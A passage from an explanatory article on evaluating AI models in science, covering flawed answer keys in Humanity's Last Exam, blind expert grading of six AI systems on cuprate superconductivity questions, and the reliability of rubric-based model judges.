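| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | Two outside teams, models and in-house experts | A repair to the question or answer | About 26% (estimated from scores) |

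The rows differ in both subject and method. The organisers note that experts often disagree more about health and medicine than about other subjects, so a figure for biology and chemistry should not be applied to mathematics, the largest subject in the set. The rows also differ in who checked the answers. A student who solves a specialised question from scratch may make the same mistake as its author, or back down when the author defends the answer. The last row includes questions with a correct answer key but a badly formatted formula, which a solver might still have understood.

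A reasonable estimate is that between one in seven and one in four of the public questions had a fault that could affect marking. The low figure comes from the people with the most reason to want a low one. The high figure comes from a team that counted every correction to the wording as a fault.

### Do experts also disagree about sound questions?

The organisers argue that a disagreement rate is not an error rate, because specialists sometimes object to correct answers. They offer three explanations. A reviewer may not know the one paper, perhaps decades old, that settles the question. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders cannot look up. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for proof that the option was true.

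The organisers' second audit supports the first explanation. In that audit, 25% of the questions drew at least one objection, but only 18% remained in dispute after the full process, so about 28% of the disputed questions turned out to be acceptable. This is expected even with careful reviewers. If three reviewers check each question and each wrongly objects to 3% of the sound ones, about 9% of the sound questions will draw at least one objection. Adding reviewers produces more wrong objections unless the project also has a way to resolve them.

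Judging by the same figures, the explanation is only partial. Nearly three-quarters of the disputed questions remained in dispute after several specialists had reviewed them and the author had been able to reply. If FutureHouse's objections had failed at the same rate, its 29% would still have been about 21%.

The second explanation may well be true of some questions, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the test. If an answer depends on an unpublished experiment, only the contributor can confirm it. If the answer were wrong, no one else could tell, and a model that gave the correct value would be marked wrong.

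The third defence applies only to multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the set. One of FutureHouse's examples shows how it might work. The question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the keyed answer is nectar. Several of the other options are species from New Zealand, where no snakeflies live, so a solver can rule those out without knowing anything about nectar. But fungus remains an option, and the question asks about recorded observations, while FutureHouse found no record of snakeflies feeding on nectar. This defence doesn't apply to the ampoule question, which has no options.

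The organisers also say their rate is similar to those of other well-known benchmarks. The four they cite cover everyday search queries, questions about photographs, conversations about a passage of text, and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. People can reasonably differ over what a photograph shows or a sentence implies, but Humanity's Last Exam required every question to have a single answer that specialists would accept. A question on which specialists still disagree after discussion fails that requirement, even if its author's answer is right.

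The results in *HLE-Verified* also bear on the reply that most disputes are honest differences of opinion. If that were so, Zhai and colleagues should have found many answers that they could neither confirm nor reject. Among the biology and medicine questions that had not passed the first stage, they judged 58.6% of the answers valid and 38.2% invalid, leaving only about 3% uncertain. Of the answers they repaired in those fields, they classified 97% as incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. One of these questions describes a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most of the eye muscles. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, but the corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve starts.

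In physics, by contrast, about two-thirds of the answers that had not passed the first stage remained uncertain. This could mean that the questions are ambiguous or that the auditors lacked the right specialists.

The auditors' own corrections are also open to dispute. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The target accepts each word with a probability equal to its own probability for that word divided by the draft model's, up to a maximum of 1. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the two roles use different routines on the chip and rounding makes their probabilities differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory,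 but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could defend the original answer. A better correction would be to specify in the question whether the rate is theoretical or measured on hardware.

### What wrong keys do to scores

Let *r* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and *m* the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. Its score is then

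(1 − *r*)*a* + *rm*.

A perfect solver answers every sound question correctly, so *a* is 1. If it never gives a wrong answer, it never matches a wrong key, so *m* is 0 and its score is 1 − *r*. If every disputed answer were wrong, such a solver would score about 85% using the organisers' first estimate of *r*, 82% using their second and 71% using FutureHouse's. The last two figures apply only to the subjects those audits covered.

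A model can score above this ceiling only by matching wrong answer keys. It might do so because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers, or because its training data contained the answers. If the estimate of *r* is sound, a score well above the ceiling is therefore a sign of contamination.

Wrong answer keys also make differences between models harder to see. Suppose one model gets 90% of the questions with correct keys right and another gets 80%. If 29% of the keys are wrong and neither model matches any of them, the models will score 64% and 57%, and the lead shrinks from ten points to seven. Both models are bound to fail the questions with wrong keys, so only 710 questions in a test of 1,000 help to compare them.

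Rubrics reduce this effect. A correct short answer loses the whole mark if the key is wrong, whereas a wrong criterion in a LifeSciBench rubric affects only the points attached to it. Losing those points can still turn a pass into a failure when an answer's score is close to the 70% threshold.

Zhai and colleagues measured the effect on real models by scoring them with the original and the corrected versions. They ran each model five times on every text-only question and averaged the results.

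| Model | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Whole set, original | Whole set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2% | 48.5% | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
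| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 29.0% |

On the changed questions, every model's score rose by at least 30 points, after rounding. The original set had understated every model's overall score by 8 to 12 points. The order of the models hardly changed after the corrections, but some of the gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 was seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original set and five behind on the corrected one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 closed more than half of its gap with Claude Opus 4.5.

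The corrected questions were also easier than the rest. Judging from the table, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions and 52% on the changed ones after correction, while Grok 4.1 scored about 24% and 43%. This fits the way a difficulty filter concentrates errors, since an easy question could usually pass the filter only if something was wrong with it.

Part of the gain may come from the models' role in the corrections. Models suggested some of the repairs and took part in the checks, so the corrected keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen model gained no more than its competitors, but neither fact rules this out. A cleaner test would use only corrections by specialists who had not seen any model's answer.

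Wrong keys also distort measurements of confidence. Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence in each answer, and its organisers found that most models were highly confident in answers that the key marked as wrong. Correction reduced the measure of this mismatch for GPT-5.2 from 63 to 28 on the changed questions, but only from 45 to 36 on the whole set. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers being marked wrong, but most of it remained.

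### Finding wrong keys with a strong model

Experts can get the answer to their own problem wrong, even when nobody has pushed them to write one that defeats a model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to produce a new answer. One problem, for example, moves a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The team asked for hard problems but kept those that models could solve.

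A leading expert in the exact area needs up to about a day to solve a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty needs much longer. Having a second person solve all 50 would therefore have been a lot to ask, whereas the models could attempt them all for a few dollars each.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programming tools, at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the team went back to the contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. The model's answers matched the contributors' corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution plays on the terms of the question.

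The paper does not report how many solutions changed. On a set of 50 questions, each wrong answer key lowers a correct solver's score by two percentage points. If only three keys had been wrong, a model that answered 98% of the questions correctly would have scored 92%, and readers would have mistaken the difference for a weakness in the model.

The stronger the model, the more likely it is that a disagreement with the key reveals an error in the key. A difficulty filter keeps exactly these disagreements, so the same arithmetic applies here. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong key, a model that solves half of the sound problems will produce fewer than one disagreement in ten that is due to a wrong key. For a model that solves 98% of the sound problems, the share is 72%. Experts who checked a weak model's disagreements would therefore spend most of their time confirming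 correct keys.

Agreement between a model and a question's writer is also evidence that the answer is right. The answers in *TheoPhysEval* are numbers that are hard to guess, so when a model and the physicist who wrote the question reach the same one independently, it is probably correct. A difficulty filter removes the questions on which they agree, so the remaining questions lack this evidence.

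If a model and an expert both rely on the same published mistake, this kind of check will miss it, because nobody looks again at a problem on which they agree. Some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers were not fully independent of a model's answers. Because the search for errors starts from a model's apparent failures, corrections can raise that model's score but almost never lower it.

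This process did not catch every fault before the final runs. An automated analysis afterwards found that two problems did not specify a convention, such as the sign or scale that physicists choose before they begin a calculation. Chandra and colleagues now accept answers based on the conventions they saw the models use. A future model that uses a different but equally valid convention could still be marked wrong.

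## Blind grading by specialists: the superconductivity study

Many questions about cuprates have no single right answer, so Guo and colleagues asked physicists to grade the replies of six AI systems. The physicists graded blind, without being told which system produced each answer.

### A field without an agreed explanation

Physicists found the first cuprate superconductor in 1986. The highest temperature at which any cuprate superconducts is about −140 °C, according to Google's own account of the study, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026). That is much warmer than the limit for traditional superconductors. Researchers can change how a cuprate behaves by doping it, which means altering its composition to add or remove electrons.

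After four decades, physicists still disagree about what makes the electrons pair. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models and specialists to sort highly cited papers on superconductors of all kinds by the mechanism they favour, and arrived at nine competing mechanisms. The 5,446 papers that gave any support to these mechanisms supported 1.8 of them on average, so a single paper often leaves more than one explanation open.

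### The questions, the papers and the systems

Guo and colleagues' panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions and answers. Some questions call for a number, such as the doping at which the Lifshitz transition occurs in LSCO, a lanthanum-based cuprate. (At this transition, the Fermi surface, which describes the states of the most energetic electrons, changes shape.) Others call for the evidence behind a contested theory. The published example prompts also include requests to rely on experimental references, link to them and answer concisely.

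The specialists also recommended 15 review articles. The team collected every paper cited in them and added 28 recent experimental papers, because the newest review dated from 2020, for a total of 3,279. A language model then classified each paper as theoretical or experimental from its title and abstract, and the team kept the 1,726 experimental ones. The specialists did not select these papers individually, and Guo and colleagues give no error rate for the model's sorting.

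Four of the systems answered from their training and from web searches. The other two drew on the selected papers through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages related to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user uploads. The team built the other, which worked in four steps.

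1. Software cut the papers into short passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for the figures and their captions.
2. When a question came in, the software found the passages whose numbers were closest to those of the question.
3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote an answer from these passages and cited the papers.
4. The software compared the question and answer with the figures and attached the five closest.

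| System | Sources | Told to present different views | Consistently returned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude 3.5, Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro | Training and web search | No such instruction described | No |
| Perplexity | Training and web search | No such instruction described | Yes |
| NotebookLM | The 1,726 papers | Yes | No |
| Custom system | The 1,726 papers | Yes | Yes |

### How the specialists graded

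The team collected the answers in early December 2024, hid the names of the systems and sent the answers to the specialists. The rubric had five graded criteria.

- **Balanced perspective:** the answer presents several views where the field disagrees.
- **Factual comprehensiveness:** it leaves out no known experimental facts.
- **Succinctness:** it is brief and clear, without repetition.
- **Supporting evidence:** it rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them properly.
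- **Relevance of images:** it includes figures from experiments that support the claim.

For each criterion, the grader gave 2 points for "good", 1 for "ok" or 0 for "bad", and could add comments. Nine specialists each graded some of the questions on the first four criteria. Two people, who may have been among the nine (the paper does not name the graders), graded the images for most of the questions, comparing only Perplexity and the custom system.

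The rubric has no criterion solely for correctness and doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a false statement. A grader might deduct points for evidence or mention the error only in the comments. In an answer about pairing symmetry, NotebookLM cited neutron scattering as support for one view. The experts marked this as false and noted that none of the references supplied with the answer mentioned neutron scattering.

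Guo and colleagues kept a specialist's grades for a question and criterion only if that specialist had graded all six systems on it. If one grader gave most answers a 2, another gave most a 1, and the generous grader stopped after three systems, those three would get higher averages because of who graded them. Dropping incomplete sets prevents this, but it also discards some work by specialists, whose time is scarce.

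### One question and ten lines of evidence

One of the 67 questions asks for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point. Ordinary phase changes, such as melting, happen when the temperature changes. At absolute zero, a material can still change phase if something else changes, such as its doping. The doping at which this happens is a quantum critical point. According to one theory, cuprates have such a point hidden beneath the superconducting phase, and fluctuations around it explain why the metal behaves strangely at higher temperatures.

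The panel expected a full answer to include ten lines of evidence. Guo and colleagues published the complete answers from NotebookLM and the custom system, and the table compares those answers with the ten lines.

| Evidence the panel expected | NotebookLM | Custom system |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum oscillations show the electrons' effective mass growing without limit | No | No |
| The specific heat has a peak at low temperature | Yes | Yes |
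| The Hall number, a measure of how many charge carriers there are, has a peak near absolute zero | Arguable | Arguable |
| The density of carriers rises from *x* to 1 + *x*, where *x* is the doping | Arguable | Arguable |
| The material's response depends on frequency divided by temperature | No | No |
| The Fermi surface changes from separate arcs to a complete surface | Arguable | Arguable |
| X-ray diffraction shows how far various kinds of order extend | No | No |
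| Ultrasound measurements show kinks | No | No |
| Resistance stays proportional to temperature down to low temperatures | Yes | Yes |
| The thermopower, the voltage that a temperature difference produces, is large at low temperature | No | No |

Each answer clearly includes two of the ten. Both also cite a change in Hall measurements around the critical doping as evidence that the Fermi surface rearranges itself. A generous grader could give credit for this in three rows, but a strict one could give none, because neither answer describes the peak, the change from *x* to 1 + *x* or the arcs. A grader with only the list and no knowledge of physics would have trouble deciding.

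The answers also contain evidence that isn't on the list. NotebookLM mentioned a proposed universal limit on how fast electrons scatter, and the custom system cited optical and neutron measurements on electron-doped cuprates. A grader has to judge whether these points are sound and whether they make up for missing ones, then give the answer a score of 0, 1 or 2. No rule sets how many of the ten lines an answer must cover to be "ok".

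The prompt is also difficult because it asks for a concise answer to a question with ten expected parts. NotebookLM wrote more than 600 words, most of them before a passage headed as the concise answer. A shorter answer would have scored higher on succinctness but probably lower on comprehensiveness.

The panel said that even the best answers covered only a small part of what it wanted. The systems missed some relevant papers in the collection that never mention quantum critical points.

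### What the scores show

Guo and colleagues show the average scores only as bars in a chart, but they give figures for their significance test. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the grades of two systems together and checks whether one system's grades tend to be higher. It suits a three-point scale because it doesn't assume that the step from "bad" to "ok" is as large as the step from "ok" to "good". The test produces a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

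| Comparison | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Succinctness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM and ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| NotebookLM and Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| NotebookLM and Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| NotebookLM and Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| NotebookLM and custom | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.25 | <0.001 |
| Custom and ChatGPT | 0.067 | 0.61 | 0.056 | 0.017 |
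| Custom and Perplexity | 0.014 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Custom and Claude | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Custom and Gemini | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.030 |

NotebookLM did significantly better than every other system on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. The custom system was significantly better than Perplexity and Claude on balance, but on comprehensiveness it did not differ significantly from any of the web systems. Guo and colleagues conclude that both systems using the selected papers outperformed the web systems, particularly in giving comprehensive and well-supported answers, but the test results don't support this for the custom system.

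On the evidence criterion, the custom system seems to have done worse than most of the other systems. The p-value for NotebookLM's lead is 0.011 over ChatGPT and about 0.0000002 over the custom system. Every system has the same number of grades, so a much smaller p-value points to a larger gap, which puts the custom system below ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, it is below Perplexity and Gemini and above Claude. All four of these differences are significant.

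NotebookLM did far better than the custom system even though both had the same papers, so good sources alone cannot explain its success. Guo and colleagues attribute the custom system's weaker results to its simple method of finding passages.

The published accounts disagree about how succinct NotebookLM is. Guo and colleagues describe it as marginally better than the web systems, whereas Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six. The second description is more likely to be right, because it fits the 600-word answer and the experts' remark that NotebookLM sometimes overdid its presentation of competing views. The caption to the test results also omits succinctness from the criteria on which NotebookLM did better, although three of its differences in succinctness are significant.

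For images, the custom system beat Perplexity with a p-value of 0.002. There were 37 comparisons in all, so one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance even if all the systems were equally good. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 37, which lowers it to about 0.0014. Eleven differences remain significant, all between NotebookLM and another system.

The test also treats the grades of two systems as independent, although the same specialist graded both systems on the same question. Because the team kept only complete sets of grades, it could have compared the systems question by question, which would have removed differences in graders' strictness from the calculation.

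### The faults that the experts kept finding

The experts were surprised by how competent the systems were. All six satisfactorily answered the question about the Lifshitz transition, which required a definite number. The systems had problems with questions that required a judgement about the literature.

The systems missed relevant papers, repeated outdated claims, and cited the wrong references for reasonable statements. NotebookLM's answer on pairing symmetry cited two papers that have nothing to do with cuprates. The four web systems often cited popular articles or unreviewed preprints, and sometimes presented a theorist's speculative interpretation of an experiment without a caveat. A non-specialist could notice that a source was a popular article, but would probably not recognise the speculation.

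None of the systems could draw conclusions from a graph. One question is about the size of vortices, the small whirlpools of current that form when a magnetic field enters a superconductor. The panel wanted a particular microscope image whose scale bar shows that the disturbance around each vortex is about 100 ångströms (a hundred-millionth of a metre) across. Neither of the systems that returned images found it. The custom system usually chose figures by their captions, and Perplexity often returned sketches or artists' impressions.

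The panel graded only first replies. Several experts found that the systems gave better answers when asked follow-up questions, so the scores may understate what a physicist could get from a longer exchange.

### What blinding prevents

Hiding the systems' names keeps graders from being influenced by reputation. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured this kind of effect by showing 556 people pairs of literary passages, one by a human author and one by GPT-4, and asking which better matched a given style. People chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels on the same passages were swapped. The difference of 13.7 percentage points came entirely from the labels. The effect may differ in size for physicists comparing AI products, because style is largely a matter of taste and the labels in this study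 contrasted a person with a machine.

Medicine has a longer record of blind assessment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* combined earlier studies and found that trials may overestimate a treatment's benefit when the people assessing the results know who received it. The reviewers had low certainty in this finding, but moderate certainty in a smaller analysis of three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trials.

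A grader may recognise a system from its answer even when the answer is unlabelled. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work by people and models. They removed model names from the files but did not change the content, and they admit that graders may have identified some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

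Uniform formatting would not hide which model wrote an answer. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a trained program could still identify the model behind a text with high accuracy when the researchers controlled length and format, and that shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy. Newer models can identify a text's source without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. A physicist reading answers about cuprates is probably much worse at this than software.

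In the superconductivity study, though, the wording of some answers may have given graders a clue to their source, even if they didn't recognise a system's style. NotebookLM begins both of the answers that Guo and colleagues published in full by describing them as "based on the provided sources". In the one on quantum critical points, it adds that it can't give links because it had received only excerpts. No ordinary web search assistant would write this. Guo and colleagues don't mention removing such phrases, and the graders belonged to the panel that had recommended the review articles. A grader could easily have guessed that the answer came from one of the two systems using the selected papers, which the study was designed to compare with the others.

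The images made the two systems even easier to tell apart. One system attached figures from journal articles and the other often attached sketches from the web, so graders who compared them would almost certainly have noticed the difference.

### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding also doesn't correct for differences in how the researchers set up the systems. They told NotebookLM to write for a reader with a PhD in physics, to prefer experimental sources and to summarise the major perspectives. The rubric rewards all three, and its first criterion is balance. They describe no comparable instructions for the web systems. They also prompted the custom system to include different points of view, but it scored no higher on balance than Gemini, so the instruction doesn't guarantee a high score. Giving all six systems the same instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

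The systems also had different access to the literature. Of the 1,726 experimental papers, 765 were freely available online, and the team obtained the other 961 from publishers. The web systems therefore had assured access to the full text of fewer than half of the papers. Guo and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's advantage to the quality of its sources, but part of that advantage may have come from papers the other systems couldn't open. Running NotebookLM with only the 765 free papers would have helped separate the two explanations.

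The people who wrote the questions also graded the answers, so they knew what a good answer should contain. But the panel's members disagree about which parts of the field matter most, and a grader may think an answer unbalanced because it gives weight to a rival interpretation. Guo and colleagues don't say whether specialists graded answers to their own questions. Having an outside specialist grade the answers too would have been a useful check.

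The superconductivity study also doesn't report how often two graders agreed. Keeping only complete sets prevents a grader who is strict with everyone from distorting the ranking, but graders' differing preferences, such as for long or short answers, can still affect it. In *GDPval*, three professionals graded each piece of work, and Patwardhan and colleagues reported that human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Without a comparable figure here, nobody can tell how much a different group of nine physicists would have changed the scores.

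Google had an interest in the outcome. Eleven of the paper's 23 authors list a Google affiliation, and three of the six systems were Google's own or used its models. Venugopalan and Kim, both writing as Google researchers, report that these three ranked in the top three for balance and comprehensiveness. Most of the physicists on the author list work only at universities and research institutes, and hiding the systems' names made it harder for any grader to favour a company. But a team that included Google staff made the choices that blinding can't protect from bias, such as the instructions to NotebookLM. Guo and colleagues do publish mistakes by the winning system and describe all six as unsuitable for serious scholarly use without expert oversight.

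### Why the grading does not scale

For one full pass, the specialists had to read 67 × 6 = 402 answers. With four text criteria, that makes 1,608 grades, or about 179 for each of the nine graders if they shared the work equally. Measuring agreement on every answer would take a second pass and bring the total to 3,216 grades. Neither total includes the images.

Each new system adds 67 answers and 268 grades. If the original graders are no longer available, their replacements may be stricter or more generous. Under the rule about complete sets, the replacements would have to grade the six old systems as well as the new one, for a total of 469 answers and 1,876 grades.

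Little besides the wording of the rubric can be reused in a new field. The organisers need a new panel, new questions and a new collection of papers. The field also has to be small enough for its specialists to define the relevant literature, and only a few people in the world could answer questions at the level of the cuprate set. Guo and colleagues call the difficulty of assembling all this a major limitation and write that the grading "does not scale either to other fields or even to newer models".

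The team also acknowledges that its results were out of date when the paper appeared in November 2025. An earlier version, *Testing LLM Understanding of Scientific Literature through Expert-Driven Question Answering*, described the same 67 questions and six systems. Some panel members had noticed that newer models handled text better, but the team had not repeated the grading.

Kim, the study's corresponding author, also led *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), for which specialists wrote 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the branch of physics that includes superconductivity. Software can check the answers, so the team could test 17 models without grading by hand. The best model, GPT-5, solved 30% of the problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% on the original problems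 and 87% after experts repaired 29 of them and dropped one. Running the newer models took no specialist time, although the repairs did.

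## Replacing expert graders with rubrics and model judges

*EuroExec* (2026) had people grade models' answers about business decisions and, like the superconductivity study, reports that newer models are hard to add once the original graders are gone. A rubric is meant to avoid this problem by having specialists write down once what a good answer contains, so that a model judge can check every later answer against it.

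### Writing and scoring a rubric

LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria for its 750 tasks. Liu and colleagues required each criterion to make one specific point, supported by the task's evidence, accepted facts or expert consensus. A grader must be able to mark the criterion as met or not met from the answer alone. Each criterion carries a number of points, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the total.

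One published task is about DNA methylation, chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. Researchers took liver samples from 80 people with NASH, an inflammatory liver disease, and 40 healthy people. They used GrimAge v2, a "clock" that estimates age from methylation, and got a higher average age for the patients. They concluded that the disease speeds up ageing in the liver. The model has to judge this conclusion, how the researchers cleaned their data, and how they handled DNA sites that the measuring chip reads twice.

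Suppose a model gives this answer (invented for illustration):

> A higher average GrimAge doesn't show faster ageing, because the patients may simply be older. Regressing GrimAge on real age and comparing the residuals would account for this. The clock's makers developed and validated it on blood, not liver. The minfi filter is unsuitable for this chip, and pOOBAH would be better. ComBat needs NASH status as a covariate and should run on M-values. Some of the paired readings come from one Type I and one Type II probe, which aren't directly comparable, so averaging them biases the clock.

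Minfi is a software package for such chips, and pOOBAH is another way to filter out unreliable readings. ComBat removes differences between batches of samples, and M-values are one of two common scales for methylation. The rubric, in simplified wording, gives this score:

| Criterion | Points | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in average GrimAge is not a measure of faster ageing | 5 | 5 |
| Faster ageing is what remains after regressing GrimAge on real age | 5 | 5 |
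| The clock comes from blood, not liver | 4 | 4 |
| The chip's probe names need converting to standard ones first | 4 | 0 |
| The minfi filter is unsuitable for this chip | 4 | 4 |
| pOOBAH estimates background from a particular signal of the Type I probes, and should replace minfi's filter | 10 | 0 or 10 |
| ComBat must take account of who has NASH | 5 | 5 |
| ComBat should run on M-values | 5 | 5 |
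| Type I and Type II readings are not directly comparable | 7 | 7 |
| The authors must look up each probe's type before deciding how to treat a pair | 12 | 0 |
| Averaging probes of different types biases the clock | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **68** | **42 or 52** |

The pass mark is 47.6 points, so the result depends on the pOOBAH criterion. The answer recommends pOOBAH but doesn't explain how it works. A strict grader would give none of the ten points and the answer would fail with 62%, while a lenient grader would give all ten and it would pass with 76%. Graders can disagree because the criterion combines two requirements, which the guidelines tell writers to avoid.

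The weights also reflect the writer's scientific judgement. The paired readings are worth 26 points, so an answer that missed this problem but was otherwise perfect would get 42 points and fail. Another specialist might weigh the three problems differently, but every model will be graded with this writer's weights. Liu and colleagues allow criteria that penalise an answer, but none of these eleven does, so a model could add a serious false statement and keep all its points.

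An answer needs seven of the ten points on a FrontierScience rubric to count as a success. Wang and colleagues describe the rubric items as pass-or-fail conditions, but a published chemistry rubric also gives half points. Its question is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules whose parts are linked by nitrogen atoms. An answer gets one point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all these links in a single step, which leaves chemists little control over them. It gets half a point for mentioning limits of the traditional method without this explanation. Half points make the decision less all-or-nothing than in the pOOBAH example, but the grader has to judge one more boundary between scores.

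GPT-5 marks all the answers using the rubric. It was also one of the models tested, and tied with GPT-5.2 for first place on the research part, at 25%. Models tend to favour answers from their own family, so a second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

### Where the expert time goes

With a rubric, experts do most of their work before the first model is tested. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 80 report-writing tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. A specialist spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing the prompt and some 15 to 60 criteria, giving a reason for each criterion, and marking answers from three models. Reviewers said 41.4% of the criteria needed improvement. Once the criteria were written, a model judge could mark about half of the set's 7,347 answer-criterion pairs for $0.70.

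Whether a rubric saves time depends on how many models the team will test. Suppose a rubric takes five hours to write and check, and an expert takes 23 minutes to grade one answer by hand, the average in a materials-science study discussed below. The rubric then starts to save time at the fourteenth model with one grader per answer, or at the fifth with three. A team comparing six systems once, as in the superconductivity study, might gain little.

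Models can help draft rubrics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists to propose a follow-up to one of their own papers and say what a successful one would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned the replies into detailed instructions and rubrics for 15 problems, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One draft criterion required a particular software setting, "bzeroflag=1". The scientist replaced it with the physical condition behind the setting, that an isolated atom has zero energy. The draft criterion could have failed a sound method that met the condition in another way, and someone who didn't know the field would probably have left it unchanged.

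### How well judges agree with experts

*ProfBench* has the largest of these comparisons. Two more specialists in the same field repeated the yes-or-no marking for 1,127 pairs of answer and criterion, and the experts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.912. The team then compared about 40 models with the experts on half of the full set. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a Macro-F1 of 79.2 out of 100, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and those it doesn't.

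Macro-F1 and kappa are on different scales. If a judge and the experts answer "yes" equally often, as they nearly did here, a Macro-F1 of 79.2 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58, well below the experts' 0.912. In chemistry, no judge scored above 70.2, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40. The experts' kappa covers the whole sample, so agreement among chemists may also be lower.

The judge that *ProfBench* adopted agreed with the experts much more closely on overall scores than on individual marks. For each of the three models whose answers the experts had marked, its overall score came within 1.3 percentage points of theirs, because wrong marks in one direction largely cancelled those in the other. The judge could therefore be good enough to compare models' averages but too unreliable to decide whether a single answer passes.

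A model judge's errors don't always cancel when the tested models are compared. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, marked the answers of OpenAI's o3 about 14 points too low on average, but those of Grok 4 less than one point too low. The ranking would be unchanged if a judge marked every model too low by the same amount, but this judge would have lowered o3's score by nearly 14 points relative to Grok 4's.

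For LifeSciBench, independent experts marked a sample of answers with the same rubrics as the automated grader. Liu and colleagues list the measures they used, including how often the experts and the grader agreed on a pass, but give no figures, so readers can't tell how often the grader gets decisions like the one about pOOBAH wrong. The statement in the FrontierScience guidelines that model and human judgements "did not meaningfully differ" also comes without figures.

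*Into the Unknown* compared its judge with authors who assessed follow-ups to their own papers. AI agents wrote the follow-ups, and each author read three without knowing which agent had written which. The authors answered three questions about each follow-up, and the researchers split the answers into separate criticisms.

| Question to the author | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
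|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

These percentages are averages over papers. Agreement was lower on questions further from what the rubrics were written to test. In one case, an author complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it motivated the new method. The judge assigned high confidence to the claim that the paper engaged with the literature, because the paper compared its method with several others. The author agreed that the paper made these comparisons but thought they explained nothing.

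The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison starts from the experts' criticisms and so can't show how often the judge finds fault where an expert sees none. A judge that failed every item would also agree with every complaint. None of the 135 papers in the full study met all the conditions, so there was little chance to see how the judge scores a good one. GPT-6 Astra, the judge, was also the highest-scoring agent, but the authors read only papers by other models, so their verdicts can't rule out that it graded its own papers leniently.

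### Agreement with which experts?

The *ProfBench* specialists rarely disagreed, but specialists in other fields disagree more often. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), eight materials scientists rated 20 recipes for making materials that two language models had written. They scored the recipes from 1 to 5 on each of seven criteria. Model judges also rated the recipes.

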